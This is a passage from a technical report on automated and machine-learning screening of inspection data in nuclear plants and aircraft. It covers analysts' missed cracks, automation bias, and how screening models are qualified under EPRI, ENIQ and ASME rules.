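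NRC's *Application of Automated Analysis Software to Eddy Current Inspection Data* (2016) explains that software can replace the primary analysts, the secondary analysts or both. Plants have usually automated the secondary analysis. Zetec (2016), which sells such software, cites an EPRI survey presented in 2015 in which over 95 percent of plants used automated analysis this way. When the primary analyst is a person, this arrangement is essentially ENIQ's independent second check. The person reads every tube and can find flaws the software misses.

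The conventional programs mostly follow fixed rules and do not learn from examples. They locate landmarks, such as the plates that support the tubes, then pick out signals above a voltage threshold and apply further rules to decide which look like known kinds of damage. If a program cannot locate all the landmarks in a tube, people analyse that tube instead. This is a useful precedent for newer models because it sends data to an analyst when the software's result is untrustworthy, whether or not it has flagged a defect. A plant could likewise require an analyst to review any scan made with a set-up that was rare in the model's training data.

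Under the EPRI guidelines that NRC describes, a supplier seeking to qualify a program must demonstrate a probability of detection of at least 80 percent, with 90 percent confidence, for every category of flaw in a common database. False calls do not affect this result. The plant then tests the program on signals typical of its own steam generators, including signals from kinds of damage that have not yet appeared there but might.

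When programs replace both analysts, two more conditions apply. The programs should be independent, which under the guidelines means that they use different types of algorithm. Products from different vendors do not meet this condition if they detect signals in a similar way. The guidelines also recommend that at least one team of human analysts review how the programs have characterised the signals.

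The independence condition matters because correlated misses weaken a pair of programs just as they weaken a model paired with an analyst. If each program flags 95 percent of flaws, both miss 0.25 percent of flaws when their misses are independent, 1.7 percent when the correlation between their misses is 0.3, and 5 percent when they always miss the same flaws.

If the team looks only at signals the programs have characterised, two automated analyses are still flag-only review, with a larger pool of flags. The resolution analyst can examine a signal that appears in only one report, but if both reports omit it, there is no disagreement to resolve and the tube passes. This limitation applies whether people or software do the first two analyses.

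The NRC's report gives some reasons to keep a person reading the data. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory ran a widely used Zetec program on recordings from a mock-up of 400 tubes with hundreds of flaws. They concluded that such programs can detect flaws as well as human teams or better if the user tolerates more false calls. They achieved the higher detection by running several sets of rules over the same stretch of tube. Their conclusion does not cover the area near the thick plate that holds the tube ends, where noise made the results unreliable.

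The program was weak on signals that its rules did not cover. Analysts can report a signal of any strength if it looks like a flaw, but the program ignores everything below its minimum strength. It can therefore miss a signal that is clear to the eye, or a new kind of damage that was absent from the qualification data. NRC's report describes manual analysis as particularly important when software has replaced both the primary and the secondary team, and suggests also using it to settle disagreements between programs.

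These rules come from an older edition of the guidelines, since Argonne completed its manuscript in January 2012. A plant has to check the current conditions in Revision 9 of EPRI's *Pressurized Water Reactor Steam Generator Examination Guidelines* (2025). Vendors still offer both options. For example, Framatome (2025) advertises automated analysis with either two passes or one. A single automated pass has no second analysis, so its misses can be found only if people also read data that the software did not flag.

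### Inspectors and rare events in the US Air Force

In *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics*, Eric Lindgren describes the US Air Force Research Laboratory's approach, which the laboratory calls assisted data analysis. Its algorithms draw on rules taken from inspectors' practice, physical simulation and machine learning, usually combining at least two of the three. Inspectors check data quality, make the final decision on each indication and deal with outliers, the unusual signals that algorithms handle badly.

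The laboratory is right to leave outliers to people, because statistical methods tend to ignore unusual features unless the training data contain enough of them. Lindgren describes a test in which researchers trained neural networks on synthetic data sets of 50 to 14,000 points. Even when the data had no noise, networks trained on the smaller sets sometimes made errors far above the average. He argues that such an error in an inspection would be equivalent to missing a large flaw.

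But inspectors can deal with a rare event only if they see it. In one application, the Air Force uses software to look for cracks in the lower forward spar cap, a structural part of the C-130 transport aircraft's wing. Developers refined the algorithms on over 2,000 inspection opportunities from salvaged parts and mock-ups, and the Air Force deployed them in 2004 after a full probability of detection (POD) study. Field teams collected the data and checked their quality. The software then analysed the data, and an engineer made the final decision on the indications it flagged as suspicious.

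People were involved at both ends of this process, but detection was flag-only review. The engineer received only what the software had picked out, so an unusual crack that the software did not recognise would not have reached them. "Human in the loop" can describe this arrangement or one in which an inspector reads every scan, so the phrase gives no assurance about misses unless the procedure also states which data the human sees.

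The laboratory's software for composite aircraft skins lets inspectors record its errors, which other programmes could copy. These parts need ultrasonic inspection over their whole area, and common criteria reject separated layers more than 6.35 mm across or porosity above 2 percent. The software highlights features that appear to exceed these limits, and an inspector decides. The inspector can mark a highlighted feature as an incorrect call, or add an indication the software did not call to the report as a missed call, with a comment.

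This gives developers examples of misses that they would not get from the flags alone. However, a report of no missed calls is reassuring only if inspectors read a lot of unflagged data, so the software should record how much they read beside the number of missed calls.

### Weighing a miss against the reading time

Estimating how much reading it takes to find one more flaw can help a plant choose. Suppose one penetration in 50 contains a flaw, so a head with 78 penetrations has 1.56 on average. The earlier examples used detection rates of 95 percent for the model and for the analyst judging its flags, and 80 percent for a full reading without flags. At those rates, reviewing only the flags misses an average of 0.15 flaws per head. If an analyst instead reads everything first and the model serves as a second check, the average falls to 0.07. This assumes that the correlation between their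 misses is 0.3 and that the person judging the extra flags dismisses 5 percent of real flaws.

Per head, the full reading adds 117 hours and finds about 0.083 more flaws, or one for every 1,400 extra hours. If flaws are ten times rarer, finding each additional one takes 14,000 hours. A plant may well think 1,400 hours worth spending to find a crack that could eventually eject a control rod, but a foundry would probably not spend that long on a casting that a later pressure test would reject anyway.

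All these inputs except the reading time are illustrative, and a plant should replace them with its own, especially the analyst's detection rate. ASTM advises measuring the existing inspection before judging whether an assisted one is at least as good. Without that measurement, a plant can easily compare the model with an analyst assumed to miss nothing.

An average detection rate also hides the size of the flaws. Lindgren (2023), in *Aviation-Based Nondestructive Evaluation Data Analytics*, points out that safety depends on the largest flaw an inspection could miss, rather than the smallest it can detect. This matters most in an aircraft part that carries a load with no backup, where one missed deep crack may do more harm than ten missed scratches. If the model's few misses could include deep cracks of an unusual shape, a high average detection rate is a weak argument for leaving the unflagged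 data unread.

In the table below, the consequence of a missed flaw is severe if the flaw could cause serious harm before another inspection or a leak reveals it, moderate if something else will probably reveal it in time, and low if a failure would be cheap and harmless. When the consequence is severe, the first human reader sees no flags, because showing them saves little or no time and makes the reading somewhat less independent. The table's entries are judgments based on the arrangements above and do not replace a particular plant's rules.

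| Consequence of a miss | Data volume | Available analysts | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | People can read it all in the time available | Enough for two full readings | Two independent human analyses and a resolution step, with the model as an extra check |
| Severe | People can read it all in the time available | Enough for one full reading | A full human analysis without flags, then the model as an independent second analysis |
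| Severe | Too large to read in full | Few | More time or more analysts. Flag-only review is defensible only if tests show very high detection for every dangerous flaw type, and people still read the critical zones in full and a random sample of the rest |
| Moderate | People can read it all in the time available | Enough for one full reading | Full review, with flags shown if trials with the plant's own analysts show that they help |
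| Moderate | Too large to read in full | Few | Flag-only review, preferably with flags from two dissimilar algorithms, plus a required random sample of unflagged data |
| Low | Very large | None for routine reading | The model alone, after qualification of all its functions, with occasional human checks of parts it has accepted |

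## What analysts miss with and without algorithmic flags

The argument for screening depends partly on how many flaws analysts find when they read everything unaided. In well-documented cases at two American plants, qualified analysts missed cracks that were visible in the recordings.

### Shearon Harris

In spring 2012, contract analysts read ultrasonic scans of all the head penetrations at Shearon Harris in North Carolina. They found cracks in four nozzles, which the plant repaired. NRC's *Shearon Harris Nuclear Plant* (2013) describes the crack they missed in a fifth. A year later, the plant asked EPRI to review the 2012 data to prepare for the next outage. On 13 May 2013, EPRI's reviewers found an indication in nozzle 49. Within two days, further evaluation had identified it as a 0.26-inch (6.6 mm) flaw overlapping the weld, and the plant shut down from 98 percent power to repair it.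 Nothing had leaked, and a new scan put the flaw's depth at about a quarter of the wall thickness.

At least two analysts qualified for the procedure had reviewed all the 2012 data. The NRC later interviewed at least seven senior examiners, who all confirmed that the indication was visible and that a qualified analyst should have identified it. But they already knew there was a flaw, which made it easier to see than it would be for an analyst searching a large volume of data. According to *Human Factors in Nondestructive Examination* (Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues, 2022), a synthesis of five years of research for the NRC, the plant's own investigation described the indication as challenging to detect.

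One of the two analysts had worked 24 days without a day off and the other 17. Their workspace was cramped and noisy, though they told investigators this was normal for an outage. They sat close together. The contract did not require them to analyse the data independently, and they gave inconsistent answers about whether they had. Duke Energy's *Licensee Event Report 2013-001-00* (2013) gives the root cause as a lack of rules on independence, fatigue and distraction. These conditions make a miss more likely, but nobody can establish which of them, if any, caused this one.

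Plant staff had also checked every datasheet for completeness and the electronic data for coverage, but they did not judge the signals, so their check could not have found the crack.

EPRI and the vendor reread all the 2012 data and found no other misses, so the original analysts had found four of the five nozzles now known to have been cracked. That matches the 80 percent rate assumed in the earlier examples, but with only five nozzles the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 28 to over 99 percent.

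For the next examination, the plant had four teams read the data in separate rooms. One vendor team worked as in 2012, a second consisted of the vendor's senior examiners, and EPRI and the plant each supplied one. The teams used several procedures, which gave some protection against a weakness in any one.

### Palisades

On 10 November 2018, an inspection of the bare metal at Palisades in Michigan revealed dried boric acid around nozzle 25, which the plant's contractor had just finished examining with ultrasound. NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant, Unit 1—Integrated Inspection Report 05000255/2019002* (2019) recounts that agency inspectors asked whether the contractor had seen any sign of a flaw or leak. In response, the contractor's staff reopened the data and found a crack 1.4 inches (36 mm) long that went all the way through the wall. They then reviewed the other nozzles and found cracks partway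 through the walls of two more.

Sanquist and colleagues recount that analysts missed the crack in eight inspections between 2007 and 2018. The analysts saw the signal but attributed it to the shape of the tube's inner surface. Their training had focused on cracks that start at the outer surface, and they discounted the possibility of an inner-surface crack. No second analyst reviewed the data independently.

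The analysts also compared each scan only with the one before it, which hid the crack's growth. Suppose a crack deepens by 1 mm between inspections and each comparison is uncertain by about 1 mm. Analysts could then see no change in any comparison, even though the first and eighth scans would differ by 7 mm. NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Vendor Inspection Report of Framatome Inc., No. 99901300/2019-201* (2019) reports that the contractor's procedure gave inadequate direction on how to review earlier data, although the company had identified this problem itself.

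At Shearon Harris, the analysts apparently failed to notice the signal, and a flag might have made them look at it. At Palisades, a flag would have directed analysts to a signal that they and their predecessors had already seen and dismissed.

EPRI tested its screening model on data from an unnamed American plant where analysts had missed or mischaracterised inner-surface cracks in several successive examinations. The description resembles Palisades. The model flagged 13 percent of the data, including every flawed region in every examination. Flagging the same amount at random would catch a given flawed region about one time in eight, so the result is good evidence that the model can detect these cracks. But the test measured only a, the chance that the model flags a flaw, and not h, the chance that the analyst accepts it, so it does not show that the analysts would have reported the cracks.

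### How often analysts miss flaws

Better reading would not have prevented every known miss. At North Anna, manual examiners missed five large cracks in a weld, and later modelling showed that their probes sent sound into the metal at 30 degrees instead of the specified 40. At Duane Arnold, inspectors found cracks in 2007 that had been present during the 1999 and 2005 inspections. Poor probe contact may have degraded the earlier signals, and the images were too coarse to distinguish cracks easily from harmless shapes. Still, in its foreword to Sanquist and colleagues' report, the NRC concludes that human factors now often contribute more than technology to missed detections.

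A count of known errors cannot include flaws that nobody has found. EPRI's *Human Factors in Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (November 2017), which concentrated on manual ultrasonics, found very few cases in the previous decade in which qualified people had failed to carry out a qualified procedure correctly. But when EPRI published this, the crack at Palisades had already gone unreported for ten years. The same limitation weakens the NRC inspectors' argument that Shearon Harris raised no general concern because existing rules had led to the discovery of the "vast majority of indications".

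Sanquist and Harrison found no published research on how people analyse encoded ultrasonic data, so they turned to radiology. In early studies, experienced radiologists missed 30 percent of abnormal chest X-rays and reported a problem in 2 percent of normal ones. Later studies found much the same pattern, although the overall error rate is only 3.5 to 4 percent. If q is the share of images that are abnormal, the overall rate is

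0.30q + 0.02(1 − q),

which gives 3.5 to 4 percent when q is between 5 and 7 percent. If only one image in 1,000 were abnormal, the overall error rate would be about 2 percent even though readers still missed 30 percent of the abnormalities. An analyst's overall error rate therefore says little about missed flaws.

Sanquist and Harrison also cite a classification of radiologists' errors. In 42 percent of cases, the reader simply missed a finding that was on the image. In another 22 percent, the reader found one abnormality and stopped looking for others, which radiologists call satisfaction of search. Overreliance on an earlier report, which is close to what happened at Palisades, accounted for 6 percent. A screening model could reduce the first kind of error but might encourage the second, because an analyst who has dealt with a flag may feel finished with that part of the tube.

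### When flags are shown and analysts can look elsewhere

Let u be the chance that, under full review with flags shown, analysts find a flaw that the model fails to flag. The arrangement then detects a share

P = a × h + (1 − a) × u

of all flaws. Under flag-only review, u is zero. A plant that pays for a full reading presumably hopes that u is as high as it would be without flags. Research on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid, gives reason to doubt this. An error of commission means following wrong advice, while an error of omission means failing to act because the aid gave no prompt. Errors of omission are the main concern here.

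In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task that included watching gauges for certain events. Some had a computer aid that announced most events, and the others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to announce an event that both groups' gauges displayed, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. The comparison isolates what happens when people with an aid receive no prompt, but the students were novices at an artificial task, so the effect may differ in size for qualified analysts.

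*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports a closer parallel, in which 20 readers examined 60 mammogram cases with a computer's marks available and 19 others examined the same cases without them. Half the cases contained cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the computer had failed to mark correctly. When the computer had placed no marks on a cancer case, readers using it made the right decision 21 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for readers without it. Some of the gap could reflect differences between the two groups of readers.

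The table applies those two percentages to the earlier example of 1,000 flaws, with a and h both at 0.95. Only the 50 unflagged flaws are affected.

| Chance of finding an unflagged flaw (u) | Unflagged flaws found | Total found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (the earlier assumption for unaided reading) | 40 | 942.5 |
| 46% | 23 | 925.5 |
| 21% | 10.5 | 913 |
| 0% (flag-only review) | 0 | 902.5 |

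At 21 percent, a full reading with flags finds only about 10 more flaws per 1,000 than flag-only review. Assuming 1.56 flaws per head, as before, the plant would spend about 7,000 extra hours for each additional flaw found, compared with about 1,800 at 80 percent.

Analysts with flags may still do better overall than analysts without them. If r is the detection rate of an unaided full reading, showing flags improves total detection when

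a > (r − u) / (h − u).

With r = 0.80, h = 0.95 and u = 0.21, the model meets the condition only if it flags more than about 80 percent of flaws. In Alberdi and colleagues' test, the computer gave incorrect output on half the cancers, so its users' worse overall performance is not surprising. A plant should apply the condition separately to each flaw type.

In *When and Why Might a Computer-aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked the eyes of 47 untrained volunteers during a similar task, looking for targets in noisy images. For some of them, an aid marked 75 percent of the targets and 10 percent of the distractors. In the first experiment, the aid helped people tell targets from distractors overall, but they missed unmarked targets more often than people without it. In the second, where the marks helped people identify an object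 rather than locate it, the researchers found neither a benefit nor a significant cost. In both experiments, people with the aid looked at a smaller share of the image. The narrower search is well supported, but whether it leads to more misses seems to depend on the task.

People can also miss a flaw they have looked at. Sanquist and Harrison cite eye-tracking studies in which radiologists looked longer at abnormalities they failed to report than at areas they correctly judged normal. A log of which regions an analyst opened would therefore show which data nobody had seen, but not whether the analyst had judged the rest correctly.

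An analyst might also notice a faint signal and dismiss it because the model has not flagged it. This is partly reasonable. If a model flags 95 percent of flaws and 2 percent of sound regions, a missing flag cuts the odds of a flaw by a factor of about 20. But the same model may flag only half of the faint flaws, so when the signal is faint, a missing flag should cut the odds only by a factor of about two. An analyst who knows only the model's average performance will give too much weight to a missing flag on faint signals, where the model is weakest.

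Direct evidence from inspection is scarce. In her doctoral thesis, *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (TU Berlin, 2015), Marija Bertovic studied automated aids for evaluating inspection data, but the aid she tested was for sizing flaws. Accepting a wrong measurement is an error of commission, so her experiment cannot show how often analysts find flaws that an aid fails to mark.

### Rare flaws, tired analysts and learned trust

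People can miss more targets simply because the targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

The effect also appears among experts at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12 percent.

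A simple model helps explain the difference. Suppose the analyst mentally scores each region by how much it looks like a flaw, and reports any region that scores above a cut-off. Scores average 0 for sound regions and 2.5 for flaws, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. With a cut-off of 1.25, the analyst misses 11 percent of flaws and falsely reports 11 percent of sound regions. If flaws are rare, the analyst learns that most suspicious signals are harmless and may raise the cut-off, say to 2.0. Misses then rise to 31 percent and false calls fall to 2 percent, although the analyst can tell flaws from sound metal as well as before.

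Cracked penetrations are uncommon. According to NRC's *Harris Special Inspection* (2013), about one-third of the American reactors susceptible to this cracking had ever had an indication in a nozzle. Qualification specimens contain far more flaws than plant data, so a test on them may overstate how well the same analyst would detect flaws during an outage.

Flags change how often analysts encounter flaws. In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 regions contained flaws, and the model at its higher threshold flagged 100 regions, 8 of which contained flaws. Flaws were therefore present in 0.1 percent of all regions, but in 8 percent of flagged regions and 0.02 percent of unflagged ones. As a result, analysts may become readier to report flaws in flagged data and more reluctant to report them in unflagged data.

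In the same model, fatigue instead reduces the information an analyst extracts from each signal, so the average impression of a flaw might fall from 2.5 to 2.0. With the cut-off still at 1.25, misses would rise from 11 to 23 percent and false calls would stay at 11 percent. Attention can also lapse altogether. Sanquist and Harrison report that fatigue grows with time on a task, particularly at night, and that radiologists who are interrupted tend to spend less time on the image when they return to it. Flag-only review reduces this problem by shortening the reading time.

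Learned trust comes from experience with a particular aid. With 1.56 flaws per head and a model that flags 95 percent of them, the model would miss a flaw about once in 13 heads. An analyst would discover the miss only by finding the flaw, and until then would repeatedly see the model succeed. Stein (2026) argues in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a review of evidence from aviation and medicine, that a very reliable aid may cause the most harm after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary.

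Some people also trust an aid more from the start. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022) found that trust measured before a simulated control-room task predicted how participants used the automation.

Reliance on an aid may also affect work done without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI, some before and some after four Polish centres introduced a detection aid. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 percent after. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, a plant that routinely uses flags cannot assume that its analysts will still read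 as well when the software is unavailable.

The three mechanisms would leave different patterns in a test with known flaws.

| Mechanism | Where misses increase | Expected effect on false calls |
|---|---|---|
| Low prevalence | Wherever analysts expect few flaws | They fall |
| Fatigue | In all data, increasingly over a shift or a run of shifts | They stay the same or rise |
| Learned trust | In unflagged data, increasingly as the model builds a good record | They fall in unflagged data |

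In practice, they would often occur together. An analyst late in a night shift, reading unflagged data from a head that has never had a crack, is subject to all three.

### What might keep analysts looking

Having the analyst sign a first reading before seeing the flags protects u, but it may reduce the benefit of the flags. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was correct. When they disagreed, they were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion. An analyst who has just passed a region as sound may similarly be reluctant to accept a flag on it. A plant could reduce this risk by having a different person judge flags on regions the first analyst passed.

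Warnings about automation bias seem to do little to reduce errors of omission. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that training some participants about this bias reduced their errors of commission but not of omission. A warning may help people question the advice an aid gives them, but when the aid flags nothing, they have no advice to question.

Two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid failed to announce. Two analysts looking at the same flags on the same screen should therefore not count as two readings. Sanquist and Harrison describe a better arrangement at one vendor, where two analysts review the same data without seeing each other's results until both have finished. But Sanquist and colleagues found no standard practice across the industry.

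Stein reports that training works better when people experience an aid's failures than when trainers only warn them that failures are possible, although it does not eliminate the bias. Trainers could give analysts practice scans with the flags removed from some real flaws, then reveal the answers afterwards. Training can also correct a specific misconception. After the Palisades discovery, the plant taught analysts what the cracks in nozzles 25 and 33 looked like before they re-examined the remaining nozzles. This training helps with known flaw types but cannot prepare analysts for one that nobody has yet recognised.

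Accountability has some experimental support. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Stein notes that accountability for procedural compliance alone did not provide the same protection. If a manager asks only whether the tube will be finished by morning, the analyst is accountable for speed.

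Explanations of the software's output are a limited safeguard against its errors. Stein describes a randomised study in which a systematically biased AI reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With explanations, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two results was not statistically significant. Screening software also normally explains only its flags, so reviewers have no explanation to examine when it misses a flaw.

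None of these measures deals with tiredness. For that, Sanquist and Harrison recommend breaks, sensible shift rotation and a quiet room with controlled access. One analyst they interviewed restarts a data set after any interruption, which takes longer but avoids resuming with reduced attention.

A plant should not rely on analysts to report whether flags affect them. In cockpit simulations that Stein describes, pilots shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert after saying they would not.

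### How far the medical evidence applies

Radiologists and ultrasonic analysts both search large sets of images for rare, faint signals, compare them with earlier examinations and decide which ones matter. The errors at Palisades also closely match categories that medical researchers had already described. The same mechanisms probably operate in inspection, including a narrower search when flags are present.

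The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. Sanquist and Harrison report that radiologists' skill does not transfer directly even from chest X-rays to mammograms. An analyst may spend 90 minutes on one penetration, whereas the experts in one mammography study took about 16 seconds to decide. Tubes in a reactor head resemble each other more than patients do, and the analyst can compare the same tube across many years. These differences could help analysts notice an unflagged crack, but the longer reading also gives fatigue more time to develop.

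The aids also differ. Older mammography software placed many false marks, which regularly reminded readers that it made mistakes. Analysts may come to trust a model more if it flags only 2 percent of the data and most of its flags are justified, because they see fewer such reminders. The effect in inspection could therefore be larger than the older medical results suggest.

A plant that plans to rely on full review with flags needs to measure u with its own analysts. It could have them read scans containing known flaws, with the flags shown in one condition and hidden in the other, and compare how often they find the flaws the model did not flag. Distinguishing a true rate of 80 percent from one of 50 percent, with the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, takes about 40 independent readings of unflagged flaws in each condition. A model that misses 5 percent of flaws would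 need about 800 flaws to produce 40 misses, so the testers would have to remove some flags deliberately. They should remove them mainly from faint or unusual flaws, because obvious flaws would make u look higher than it will be in service.

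## Testing the screening algorithm before it is used

Once a plant adopts flag-only review, it can learn very little from its own inspections about a, the chance that the model flags a flaw. It has to measure this chance beforehand, on specimens with known flaws. In 2022, EPRI proposed a way to make this measurement part of the formal qualification of a procedure for reactor head penetrations.

### EPRI's proposed sequence

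The applicant writes the model's role into the inspection procedure and hands every algorithm it plans to use to the qualification body, the organisation that runs and marks the test. From that point the model is frozen, and any change to it would invalidate the qualification. The specimens are blind, meaning that neither the developers nor the candidate analyst know where the flaws are. The test has four steps:

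1. Technicians scan the specimens as the procedure directs, usually in the same way as for an inspection without AI.
2. Staff load the recordings onto the computer that runs the model, which produces a report of flagged regions.
3. The qualification body checks whether the model has flagged every flawed region within the procedure's scope. If any is unflagged, the procedure fails and the test ends.
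4. If the model has flagged them all, the candidate reviews the flagged regions and nothing else. The qualification body marks the candidate's calls against the usual criteria for detection and false calls.

The flag check in step 3 applies the 100 percent detection rule directly to the model, since the candidate cannot recover an unflagged flaw.

Whether a candidate's score exposes the model's failure depends on the pass mark. Suppose a test for analysts has 10 flaws and allows two misses. If the model flags nine, every good candidate finds all nine and passes. Analysts' own misses vary from person to person, which is a reason to allow a few, but the frozen model would miss the same flaw in every test, and probably similar flaws at every plant. Without a separate check of the model, the allowance for human error would hide this fixed fault. The check also shows whether the model or the analyst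 caused a failure.

The flag check does not limit how many regions a model can flag. A model that flagged every region would pass, since the false-call criteria apply only to the candidate's calls. This would save no time, but it would be harmless in itself because the candidate would read everything. It is a more serious problem if the model flags much more of the specimens than it would flag at a plant, because some flaws may then fall in flagged regions by chance.

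EPRI designed the sequence for region flags and allows for variations. For instance, if the procedure requires analysts to read a margin on either side of each flag, the qualification body could count a flaw in that margin as one the candidate had a chance to find.

### Why a few worst cases are not enough

According to ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), qualification combines practical trials with a technical justification, a written case that collects all the evidence for an inspection's capability. Trials can include only a limited number of flaws, so the justification has to show that the inspection would have done equally well on any other flaw it is supposed to find.

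In conventional ultrasonic testing, a few carefully chosen worst cases can represent a whole range of flaws. If a procedure can detect a shallow crack at the most difficult angle, it should also detect a deeper crack at an easier angle, because that crack should return a stronger signal.

A trained model may not follow this ordering, because its score depends on how closely a signal resembles the flaws in its training data. In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) describe a neural network trained on scans of a stainless steel plate with four saw cuts, each about 30 percent as deep as the plate was thick. The network was then applied to a section of stainless steel pipe with three thermal fatigue cracks, the deepest of which went 66 percent of the way through the wall. It identified none of the 128 images that contained flaw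 signals.

It also raised no false alarms on the 352 sound images, so its overall accuracy was 73 percent. The pipe differed from the plate in shape as well as in flaw type, so flaw type may not be the only cause. Still, the crack's greater depth did not help the network find it.

ENIQ's 2021 recommended practice on machine learning therefore expects the justification to rely more on experiments and less on physical reasoning. It keeps the physically difficult flaws in the trial and suggests that flaw types under-represented in the training data may also count as worst cases. For EPRI's penetration model, these would include cracks that run around the tube, because the scans available for training contained only cracks that ran along it. EPRI's developers added cracks around the tube as virtual flaws. These cracks are also more dangerous, so a qualification should include many physical examples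 of them.

The applicant also has to rule out overfitting, in which a model performs well on the data used to develop it but fails on flaws it has not seen. For example, a model might learn the background noise of one mock-up and flag the places where that mock-up had cracks. ENIQ distinguishes between training data, test data that developers use to monitor the training, and qualification data for the final evaluation. Developers can also train several versions on different portions of the data and compare the results. Large variation means that performance depends heavily on which examples were in the training set.

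Training and test data are not independent if they contain the same crack, even in different files. Suppose developers record one real crack, then insert altered copies of its signal into 100 scans. If 80 of these scans are used for training and 20 for testing, the model is tested on a crack it was trained on. Keeping all copies of a crack in the same set, and preferably all scans of a specimen, prevents this.

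### One blind trial

European qualifications have traditionally tested the inspection procedure in open trials and the inspectors in blind trials. In an open trial, the inspection team knows about the flaws and explains its results in detail to the qualification body. For machine learning, ENIQ recommends combining the two in a single blind trial, partly because the operator has a smaller role. This trial is also a final check against overfitting, so the developers must not have used its data or learned its details.

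The trial can include flaws smaller than the detection target, which is the smallest size the inspection has to find. To pass, the model would typically have to detect every flaw at or above the target. Smaller flaws do not count towards the result, but they show how much margin the model has. If the target is 3 mm, the qualification body can be more confident in a model that flags everything down to 2 mm than in one whose detection rate drops sharply at 2.9 mm.

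The 2026 methodology has no machine-learning rules of its own, but it adds the 2021 practice to its list of recommended practices. Its general advice still favours testing procedures in open trials and qualifying people separately, so that the qualification body can identify exactly where a weakness lies. This conflicts with the single blind trial. For a screening model, the advice on machine learning is more convincing. An open trial is informative when a person can explain why a signal looks like a crack, but a model may offer little more than a score. An open trial would also let developers tune the model to the flaws in the test. EPRI's sequence largely resolves the conflict, because the specimens stay blind and the flag check still separates the model's failures from the analyst's.

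ENIQ also considers a procedure unsuitable for qualification if it does not fully describe its decision steps, because the result could then depend too much on an expert's experience. Nobody can write out the decision steps of a large neural network. The 2021 practice deals with this by treating a frozen model like any other software package. The applicant documents the algorithm, data, key parameters and version number, but does not have to justify every parameter inside the model. This documentation does not explain why the model flags one signal and passes another, so the evidence has to come from testing.

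The 2026 methodology requires the plant to specify the types, sizes and positions of flaws that the inspection must find before qualification starts. These may be flaws that have already occurred or ones that engineers think could occur, based on experience elsewhere. If nobody can specify them, ENIQ states that qualification is not possible. Qualification therefore gives no assurance that a model will find a kind of crack that nobody anticipated. This matters most in flag-only review, where people do not read the unflagged data.

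The applicant must also submit every technical change, which would include retraining, to the qualification body. Under EPRI's proposal, on-site retraining like that in its field trial would invalidate a model's qualification. A plant that wants a model adapted to its own tubes should therefore collect the data at one outage, retrain the model afterwards and allow time for reassessment before the next outage.

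### American rules in progress

American nuclear plants have to prove that their ultrasonic inspections work because earlier inspections missed flaws. According to EPRI Journal, inspectors had not adequately detected and characterised flaws that later led to leaks. EPRI, the NRC and the owners of boiling water reactors responded with a programme of testing and training. The NRC later decided that all plants needed formal qualification rules.

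These rules are in Appendix VIII of Section XI of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) boiler and pressure vessel code. Appendix VIII requires practical demonstrations covering procedures, equipment and people. It already contains a short article on computer algorithms, VIII-4200, in a part that, according to PNNL, sets tolerances for essential variables, the features of an inspection that significantly affect its result. The tolerances therefore help determine when a modified system still counts as the qualified one.

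In January 2025, Orihuela and Swain (2025) told the NRC in *NDE-related Action Items* that a revision of the article was in progress. The revision would give guidance on using and qualifying machine learning, and the code's glossary would define assisted and autonomous data analysis. Neither change had a ballot date. If ASME adopts the changes, the NRC will still have to incorporate an edition of the code that contains them into its regulations. In February 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed a rule that would incorporate the 2023 edition, which predates the planned revision.

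The testing protocol was also unfinished. EPRI (2025) reported in February that it was working on one, and that vendors could already develop AI-assisted procedures for qualification under the ASME code. NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) lists a presentation on "AI Qualification Protocol Development" at a January 2026 meeting with industry. At that point, an American vendor could apply for qualification under the general rules, which include a 100 percent detection requirement, but rules specific to machine learning were still being developed. Europe was further ahead, as the qualified inspection at Ringhals shows.

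EPRI advises that a plant can use its tool as a backup to human review without qualifying it, while ENIQ requires qualification for any use. EPRI's advice is reasonable if qualified analysts have already completed a full review and the plant gives the model no credit for finding flaws. If the plant later shortens the human review because the backup has worked well, it is relying on a model that has never passed a qualification test.

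### What a perfect score proves

A model can pass its qualification test by detecting every flaw and still have a true detection rate below 100 percent. If the model flags each flaw with probability a, independently of the others, the chance that it flags all n flaws in a test is aⁿ. A model with a = 0.90 has a 35 percent chance of flagging all of 10 flaws, so a perfect score on 10 flaws does little to rule out a true detection rate of 90 percent.

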